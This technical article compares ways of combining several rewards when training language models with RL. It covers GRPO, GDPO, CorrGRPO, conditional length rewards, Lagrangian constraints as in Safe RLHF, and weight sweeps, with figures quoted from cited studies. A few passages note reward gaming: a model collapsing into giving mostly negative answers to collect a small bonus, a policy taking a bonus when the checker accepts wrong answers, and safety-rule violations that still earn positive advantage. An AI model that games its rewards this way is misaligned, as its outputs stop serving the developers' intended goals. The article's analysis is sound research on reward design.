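On AIME, GDPO shortened the smallest model's responses with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lowered the model's accuracy by 6.7 points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, though, so the 6.3-point gap between the methods is about two problems. Over all five benchmarks, GDPO's lead was 3.2 points for the smallest model and less than one point for the other two. The smallest model's GRPO run also began to deteriorate after about 400 steps, so an earlier checkpoint might have narrowed the gap. Unlike the tool-calling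 figures, these are not averages over repeated training runs.

GDPO didn't stop the model from learning the easier reward first. With both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness dropped for a while. The length reward stayed close to its maximum for the remaining 400 steps.

### A nearly saturated reward

Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts stay within the limit. The standard deviation of the length reward is 0.24, and the one long rollout gets a standardised score of −3.9. In a group split evenly between long and short, the scores are only −1 and 1. When one rollout differs from all the others in a group of $G$, its score has magnitude $\sqrt{G-1}$.

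Now suppose that half of the 16 answers are correct, and that the long rollout is one of the correct ones. With equal weights, the advantages are:

| Rollout | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Wrong and short | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Correct but long | −0.88 | −2.87 |

GRPO penalises a wrong answer and a long correct answer equally, as the weights specify. GDPO penalises the long correct answer almost four times as much as the wrong one. This is useful if the length limit is strict, and it may explain why the longest responses in the mathematics experiment kept getting shorter under GDPO but grew again under GRPO. It is harmful if going one token over the 4,000-token limit hardly matters, or if the unusual score is a mistake by the checking program.

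Standardising can shift the balance between two 0-or-1 rewards by a factor of about two at most, because any such reward that varies within a group of 16 has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5. With a continuous reward, the shift has no such limit. If 16 responses differ by a few tokens and the length reward falls smoothly with length, GDPO scales the small differences in reward up to a standard deviation of 1.

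*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on the small constant in GDPO's divisors to stabilise nearly constant rewards. That constant prevents division by zero when every rollout has the same score, but a typical value such as 0.0001 makes no practical difference when one rollout in 16 has a different score.

GRPO also has an amplification problem, which the same paper describes and GDPO largely removes. When rollouts that score high on one reward score low on the other, their totals can be almost equal, and GRPO then divides by a standard deviation close to zero. Suppose four rollouts score (1, 1, 0, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1, 0.98) on the other, so their totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. GRPO gives the last rollout an advantage of −1.73, although its total is only 0.02 lower than the others, while GDPO gives it −0.02 before the batch step.

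### What a weight means under GDPO

Under GDPO, a weight sets the value of one standard deviation within a group. With fixed scales, a weight of 1 on each of two 0-or-1 rewards means that a success on one is worth a success on the other. With GDPO, the exchange rate depends on the prompt. For groups of 16 and equal weights, it works out as follows:

| Correct | Within the limit | Value of meeting the limit, in correct answers |
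|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 1.0 |
| 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 2.1 |
| 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 0.5 |
| 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 1.0 |

These rates also change during training, so GDPO doesn't maximise the average of any fixed reward. For 0-or-1 rewards, one can work out what it maximises instead. Let $p_k$ be the policy's success rate on reward $k$ for one prompt. With very large groups, and ignoring the batch step, the update direction is

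$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{\nabla p_k}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}} \;=\; \nabla \sum_k w_k \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}.$$

The arcsine curve is steepest at its two ends. Raising a success rate from 90% to 100% adds 0.64 to the objective, as does raising it from 0% to 10%, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20. A developer who cares about reliability might prefer this to a straight line, but it's a choice about what to value that the weights don't show. Rewards with more than two possible values generally have no such formula.

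Standardising also changes how a developer can enforce a rule. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents to support caregivers, points out that a response that violates a safety rule can get a positive advantage under GDPO if it does well enough on the other rewards. Any weighted sum has this risk, but with fixed scales a developer can raise the penalty for a violation, for example from 1 to 100, until the other rewards can't outweigh it. Under GDPO, raising the penalty has no effect because the standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the developer has to raise the weight instead.

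### Independent comparisons

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, compared their own method with two baselines, GRPO and GDPO, and repeated the training runs. The tasks were writing database queries (text-to-SQL), following instructions with several constraints, and calling tools. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs. "Live" and "Non-Live" are two parts of the tool-calling benchmark.

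| Task | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 3B | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.7 |
| | 7B | 70.9 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 |
| Instructions | 4B | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.8 |
| | 7B | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |
| Tools, Non-Live | 1.5B | 78.0 ± 0.8 | 79.3 ± 1.7 |
| | 3B | 81.8 ± 0.8 | 82.4 ± 0.5 |
| Tools, Live | 1.5B | 64.8 ± 0.6 | 67.1 ± 2.4 |
| | 3B | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.4 |

GDPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, but mostly by less than the variation between runs. Its results also varied more between runs than GRPO's in six of the eight, despite its reputation for stability. GDPO learned faster in one case, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model reaching a format reward of 0.8 in tool calling after a median of 19 steps, compared with 34 for GRPO.

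The small gains make sense for the first two tasks, where every reward is 0 or 1 and the spreads can't differ much. GDPO should help more when the raw scales are far apart. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues tested such a case in *Two is better than one* (May 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without an answer key, using two rewards that the model generates itself. One is the share of sampled answers that agree with the one being scored, so it lies between 0 and 1. The other measures how confidently the model predicts each token, and its values vary much more.

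Joarder and colleagues compared GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before summing, with summing the rewards first and then standardising. They gave each reward a weight of 0.5 and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. On the GSM8K test, the run with separate standardisation peaked at 73.0% and still scored 67.2% at step 280. The run that summed first peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. Throughout that run, the confidence reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's. With separate standardisation, the two gradients were about equal.

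This is good evidence that a large difference in scale does damage, though it comes from one run per method. It's weaker evidence that the scales need constant updating. If the gap stays between 10 and 20 throughout training, a fixed factor of about 15 on the agreement reward should remove most of it, but Joarder and colleagues didn't try that. Their comparison also included a penalty on the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the policy less varied. Without that penalty, the model's accuracy fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260, despite separate standardisation.

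*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on two rewards together, one from a checklist of the prompt's requirements and the other from a learned preference score. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both. Combining the rewards helped, but any reasonable weighted sum might have had the same effect.

The clearest negative report is *What Broke & Why*, which describes four variants of GDPO. None beat a baseline in which a response earned the secondary rewards only if it was correct. The first variant standardised five rewards, and the author blames its failure on dilution. If the rewards had equal weights and were uncorrelated, correctness would indeed have had a correlation of only 0.45 with their sum. Two of the other variants had technical problems, one of them running out of memory, so these logs are better evidence about the first variant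 than about GDPO in general.

### Changing only the divisor

CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps GRPO's numerator but builds the divisor from the correlations between the rewards instead of their covariances:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{j} \rho_{kj}}}.$$

In the earlier example, where one reward accounts for 91% of GRPO's variance, GRPO divides by 3.94 and CorrGRPO by 2.32. Every advantage in the group is therefore 70% larger under CorrGRPO, but the weights still determine how much of one reward offsets a loss in another.

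Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on writing code, with seven rewards and weights from 0.05 to 0.60. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO and GRPO performed about the same except at the largest size. CorrGRPO did better at every size, even though it doesn't change the balance between the rewards.

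The size of the updates may be part of the reason. The seven rewards can add up to at most 1.5, so GRPO's divisor can't exceed about 0.75. CorrGRPO's divisor is at least 1 if none of the correlations are negative, and about 3.2 if four rewards vary and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Its advantages would then be several times smaller, so any KL penalty would have more influence. Hu and colleagues also observed that policies trained with CorrGRPO often stayed varied for longer, as one would expect from smaller updates. A GRPO run with its advantages scaled down to the same average size would test this explanation.

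### GDPO or a calibration pass?

GDPO differs from plain GRPO in three ways: it puts the rewards on a common scale, chooses that scale separately for each group, and divides the result by the spread of the whole batch. A calibration pass can also put the rewards on a common scale, and Hugging Face's library has an option to make GRPO divide by the batch's spread instead of the group's. Using both would preserve the difference between totals of 1 and 2, keep a small weight small in groups where every rollout is correct, and keep the trade-off between rewards the same for every prompt. None of the experiments above included this combination, so they can't show whether choosing the scale separately for each group adds anything.

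Normalising each reward at every update adds noise. For normally distributed scores, a standard deviation estimated from four rollouts has a typical error of about 42%, and one from 16 rollouts about 18%. A calibration pass with four rollouts for each of 128 prompts would estimate the average standard deviation to within about 4%, if the prompts had similar standard deviations. But that estimate goes out of date as the policy changes, whereas GDPO makes a new one at every update.

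Fixed scales fail if the policy never earns a reward during the calibration pass, because there is no spread to divide by. GDPO gives that reward no influence until a rollout earns it. Late in training, when nearly every rollout earns a reward, fixed scales penalise the rare failure less than GDPO does. For example, if half of the responses met the length limit during calibration, the fixed divisor would be 0.5. If one rollout in 16 later exceeded the limit, it would score −1.9 with fixed scales and −3.9 with GDPO.

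The two methods differ little in how much compute they need. GDPO adds only a few averages over scores that training already computes. In the tool-calling experiment, a calibration pass with 2,048 responses would have required as much generation as one of the 100 training steps. GDPO does save the developer some work, because they don't have to recalibrate when the definition of a reward changes.

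## What can be done when changing the weights does not change the behaviour?

Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't guarantee that a developer can steer the policy by changing their weights. In *GDPO*, the NVIDIA team tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with four different weights on staying within 4,000 tokens. The weight on correctness was always 1. The table gives results on AIME, where the model before RL scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses:

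| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight had almost no effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. Cutting it to a quarter had a visible effect, but responses still stayed within the limit more than 95% of the time. The NVIDIA team conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another.

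### Why an easy reward can win at almost any weight

Suppose that on some problem, a response within the limit is correct with probability $p_s$ and a longer one with probability $p_\ell$. If the length reward has weight $w$, the short response earns $p_s + w$ on average and the long one earns $p_\ell$. The long response is therefore worth writing only if

$$p_\ell - p_s > w.$$

Extra thinking has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points at a weight of 0.5, and by more than 25 at a weight of 0.25. It helps that much on few problems, especially since the NVIDIA team cut off training responses at 8,000 tokens, which left at most 4,000 extra tokens for finding the answer.

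The AIME results suggest the weight at which the trade-off becomes close. GRPO with a length-reward weight of 1 reduced over-long responses by 83.5 percentage points and accuracy by 5.2 points. That change increases the weighted sum of the rewards at any length-reward weight above 5.2/83.5 ≈ 0.06. The estimate is crude, because RL without a length reward might have raised accuracy. If it is anywhere near right, all four weights were far too high to produce a real compromise, and the policy did roughly what the combined reward favoured.

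GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably adds to the problem, because it cancels the length weight whenever the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since GDPO keeps the weight in those groups and was no more responsive to changes in it. GDPO, however, magnifies rare failures. If eight of 16 answers are correct and one response is too long, staying within the length limit is still worth slightly more than one correct answer at a length weight of 0.5, and about half of one at 0.25.

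### When extra weight on a reward lowers it

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes a different kind of failure, in two models trained to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. Three automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, measured whether a diagram followed the rules of the notation, how readable it was, and how closely it matched a reference diagram. An invalid diagram got −1. The training algorithm, GSPO, computes advantages within groups, as GRPO does.

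Rombach and colleagues compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weightings that emphasised one score at a time. They also ran the equal weighting twice, through two separate implementations of the same formula. These are the results for models that had first learned from example diagrams:

| Model | Emphasis | Rules | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid diagrams (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
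| | Equal, other implementation | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 |
| | Rules | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| | Readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen 14B | Equal | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| | Equal, other implementation | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.584 | 101 |
| | Rules | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| | Readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
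| | Faithfulness | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

With Llama, giving a score more weight made that score worse than it was under equal weights in all three cases. Qwen was partly steerable. Extra weight on readability raised readability but lowered the rules score, while extra weight on faithfulness lowered faithfulness and produced the most readable diagrams of all. Rombach and colleagues suggest that readability is the easiest score to improve because a model can always draw a simpler diagram, whereas faithfulness depends on a reference that the model is never given.

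The study recommends equal weights as the default. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because two implementations of the same equal-weight reward differed by 0.057 on the rules score when used to train Llama. When training started from a Llama model that hadn't learned from example diagrams, they scored 0.839 and 0.664. From that starting point, the weighting that emphasised faithfulness scored 0.867 for rules, 0.935 for readability and 0.588 for faithfulness, better than the main equal-weight run on all three. The study's significance tests compare outputs on the 105 test descriptions, so they don't account for differences between training runs.

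The penalty for invalid diagrams may also have limited the effect of the weights. Before RL, the fine-tuned Llama model produced valid diagrams for only 36 of the 105 descriptions. If every response in training had that same chance of being valid, about 80% of groups of four would have contained both valid and invalid diagrams. The gap between an invalid diagram at −1 and a decent one at 0.8 is 36 times as large as a difference of 0.05 between two valid ones. Early updates would therefore have depended mostly on validity under any of these weightings.

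### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

If a policy can get an easy reward without doing the main task, one remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the main one. In a second set of runs, the NVIDIA team gave the length reward only to responses that were correct and within 4,000 tokens.

A wrong answer now earns nothing, a long correct one earns 1, and a short correct one earns $1+w$. On average, a short response earns $(1+w)p_s$, so the long response is worth writing if

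$$\frac{p_\ell}{p_s} > 1 + w.$$

The choice between short and long responses now depends on the proportional improvement in the chance of being correct. On a hard problem where short responses succeed 10% of the time and long ones 30%, the ordinary length reward favours short responses at any weight above 0.2, while the conditional one favours them only above 2. On an easy problem with success rates of 80% and 95%, the thresholds are much closer, at 0.15 for the ordinary reward and 0.19 for the conditional one. Conditioning should therefore relax the limit mainly on hard problems.

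The results fit this. With GRPO and a weight of 1, the share of over-long responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2% on AIME, but only from 0.5% to 2.7% on the easier MATH benchmark. The AIME results at all four weights were:

| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
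| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At a weight of 1, conditioning raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO. It also prevented most of the early drop in correctness while the model learned to be brief.

According to the NVIDIA team, the models also respond more predictably to the weight after conditioning. This holds for GRPO, where accuracy and the over-limit rate both rise steadily as the weight falls. But with GDPO, the over-limit rate jumps between weights of 1 and 0.75 and then barely changes. The team don't report repeated runs for either sweep, so the jump could be due to chance.

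It is also unclear whether conditioning gives better trade-offs than lowering the weight on the ordinary reward. In one comparison with GRPO, the ordinary reward at a weight of 0.25 and the conditional reward at a weight of 1 both reached 53.3% on AIME, but 4.9% of responses were over the limit with the ordinary reward and 29.2% with the conditional one. GDPO with the conditional reward was more accurate than any run with the ordinary reward, but it also produced more long responses, and nobody tried weights below 0.25 on the ordinary reward.

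Conditioning fails when the policy rarely succeeds at the main task. If each answer has a 2% chance of being correct, about 72% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer and give no signal about length. A strict condition can also discard useful information. In the NVIDIA team's programming experiments, a program had to pass every test before its length counted, so one that passed 99 tests out of 100 got no credit for brevity.

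When every answer in a group is correct, the conditional reward is the same as the ordinary one, and GRPO still cancels its weight. Raising the weight also no longer affects length alone. It increases the reward for being correct, since a short correct answer scores $1+w$ more than a short wrong one. If the checking program accepts a wrong answer, the policy can receive the bonus as well as the reward for correctness.

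### Setting a target instead of a weight

A developer who wants 95% of responses to stay within the limit can make that a requirement and let the algorithm search for the weight. The problem is then to maximise the average main reward $J_m$ subject to $J_\ell \ge c$, where $J_\ell$ is the share of responses within the limit and $c$ is the target, here 0.95.

The standard method introduces a *multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$ and combines the two quantities:

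$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_m(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_\ell(\pi) - c\big).$$

Training updates the policy to raise $L$ and the multiplier to lower it. If the policy misses the target, the bracket is negative, so a larger $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If the policy meets the target, the lowest value of $L$ is $J_m$. The best policy against the worst multiplier is therefore the one with the highest main reward among those that meet the target.

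For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $-\lambda c$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J_m + \lambda\,\nabla J_\ell.$$

This is the gradient of a weighted sum with weights of 1 and $\lambda$. The multiplier is a mixture weight, and the algorithm adjusts it after each measurement:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - J_\ell)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If 80% of responses meet a 95% target and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.015. It keeps rising until the policy reaches the target, and falls if the policy overshoots. If it settles, it settles either at zero, because the policy meets the target anyway, or at the exchange rate between the two rewards at the target.

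The developer no longer has to put the rewards on a common scale. Multiplying the length reward and its target by ten leaves the constrained problem unchanged and makes the final multiplier a tenth as large. The developer does need to change how fast the multiplier adjusts, because each step becomes ten times as large while the multiplier's final value is a tenth of what it was.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this method to RLHF in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. They wanted every response to score as safe, but RL can't easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average harm score instead. Their update changes the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive, and divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$. The effective weights are therefore $1/(1+\lambda)$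 on helpfulness and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on avoiding harm.

After three rounds of training, the share of responses that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the drop isn't evidence for the multiplier in particular.

A better test compares the changing multiplier with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the harm score. GPT-4 judged each trained model against the model before RL. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the changing multiplier did.

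It's unclear why the multiplier does better than fixed weights. If it settles at some value, training with the weight fixed at that value has the same optimum, except where a flat stretch of the Pareto front gives many policies the same total reward. Dai and colleagues may have missed the right fixed weight, which could lie between 1 and 2, or the changing weight may have led the policy along a better path during training. A run with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value would distinguish between these explanations.

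A constraint on the average harm score can be met even when some responses are seriously harmful. Nine responses with a harm score of −2 and one with a score of 18 average zero. Dai and colleagues required an average of −3 or lower in the second and third rounds, which leaves a margin but doesn't remove the problem. If no policy can meet the target, the multiplier keeps growing until the main reward hardly matters. If the measurements lag behind the policy, the weight can swing back and forth.

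*Safe RLHF* used PPO and estimated separate advantages for helpfulness and harm before combining them. If a developer instead put the multiplier $\lambda$ inside GRPO's total reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel it in groups where the responses tie on the other reward, however small the algorithm made $\lambda$. Applying $\lambda$ to separately computed advantages, without dividing by the group's standard deviation afterwards, avoids this.

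### A bonus too small to overturn the main reward

Another approach keeps the sum but limits the damage the secondary reward can do. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward was the answer's F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and runs from 0 to 1. The secondary reward, also from 0 to 1, measured how much progress the searches made in finding evidence. They multiplied it by 0.25 and added it to the F1 score.

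The bonus can never exceed 0.25, so it can reverse the ranking of two answers only when their F1 scores differ by less than 0.25. To find out how often that would happen, Huang and colleagues took 768 groups of five saved rollouts from short training runs and recomputed the totals with several coefficients. They tried two measures of evidence, coverage and answer matching. Coverage was the share of the necessary facts that the model had found, counting a fact only if the model had also found the facts it depended on. Answer matching was 1 if any retrieved document contained the reference answer.

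| Coefficient | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs reversed, coverage | 0.19% | 0.38% | 0.57% | 0.73% | 1.99% |
| Pairs reversed, matching | 0.38% | 0.76% | 1.49% | 2.45% | 3.90% |
| Advantage signs reversed, coverage | 0.14% | 0.42% | 1.02% | 2.03% | 4.62% |
| Advantage signs reversed, matching | 0.42% | 0.92% | 2.49% | 4.39% | 7.29% |

The percentages for pairs are out of the 2,617 within-group pairs whose F1 scores differed. At a coefficient of 0.25, the bonus reversed the order of about 15 of these pairs with coverage and 39 with matching. This check uses only saved rollouts and their separate scores, so a developer who logs these can run it in minutes without training a model.

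The reversal count leaves out the 332 of 768 groups in which all five answers had the same F1 score. In these groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient. The coverage bonus produced an update in 63 of them, and the matching bonus in 49, at every coefficient in the table.

For a search agent this is mostly good, since finding some of the evidence is better than finding none, even if the answer is wrong. For other rewards it can be disastrous. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, a bonus of 0.1 for negative answers was too small to make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, which earned 0.9, but the smaller model still collapsed into giving almost only negative answers.

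Even without ties, preserving the ranking doesn't protect the main reward. In the NVIDIA team's first sweep, a long correct answer scored higher than a short wrong one at any length weight between 0 and 1. Yet at weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the policy wrote short responses almost every time. A short response is certain to earn the length bonus, while a longer one only improves the chance of being correct. Counting reversals can't detect this problem because it compares finished responses.

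On seven question-answering benchmarks, Huang and colleagues' bonus raised the average F1 score from 51.3% to between 52.6% and 52.8%, depending on the measure of evidence. They got better results when they left the total reward unchanged and added credit only to the tokens of the search query that found the evidence. With a simpler coverage score that ignored dependencies between facts, this method reached 54.3%, compared with 52.6% for the bonus. When they shuffled the credit among searches at the same step of different rollouts, the score fell to 52.2%. The bonus and the token-level credit may also have differed in the strength of their updates, but for rewards that depend on a particular part of the response, where the credit goes may matter more than its weight.

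### How to run an informative weight sweep

A developer can also use saved rollouts to decide which weights are worth trying in training, by computing every rollout's advantage at each candidate weight and comparing the results. Suppose a group contains four responses: one correct and short, one correct and long, one wrong and short, and one wrong and long. GRPO's advantages at length weights of 0.5 and 0.25 then have a correlation of 0.98, so the model would probably learn much the same thing from groups like this with either weight.

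A sweep should space the weights by a constant factor, because their ratio to the weight on the main reward is what matters. The NVIDIA team's sweep from 1 to 0.25 covers only a factor of four. A sweep of 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 covers a factor of a hundred with one more run, and would have included weights on both sides of the rough estimate of 0.06. If the behaviour changes sharply between two neighbouring weights, the next runs should use weights between them. The sweep should also include zero. If a run at 0.01 behaves like the run at 1 and quite unlike the run at 0, the size of the weight isn't controlling the behaviour, and cancellation in tied groups is a likely reason.

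Repeating runs with different random seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy between repeated runs was 0.91 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard error of 1.3 points, and reducing it to 0.5 would take seven runs at each weight. Few developers can do that many runs for a whole sweep. Two runs at each of six weights are more realistic, and fitting a trend across all twelve uses the data better than comparing weights in pairs. Testing one model on more prompts doesn't replace these repeats, as the two equal-weight Llama runs show.

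The results should include the raw average of each reward, because the weighted total changes with the weights even when the behaviour doesn't. For example, a policy with 53% accuracy and 98% of responses within the length limit has a total of 1.51 at a length weight of 1 and 0.78 at a weight of 0.25. It also helps to report the share of responses that are both correct and within the limit, which can't be calculated from the two averages, and the share of groups in which every response has the same correctness reward.

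Each average needs to cover every response, including failures. Rombach and colleagues averaged their quality scores over valid diagrams only, and emphasising faithfulness reduced Llama's rules score from 0.93 to 0.80, which looks tolerable. With invalid diagrams counted as zero, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.29.
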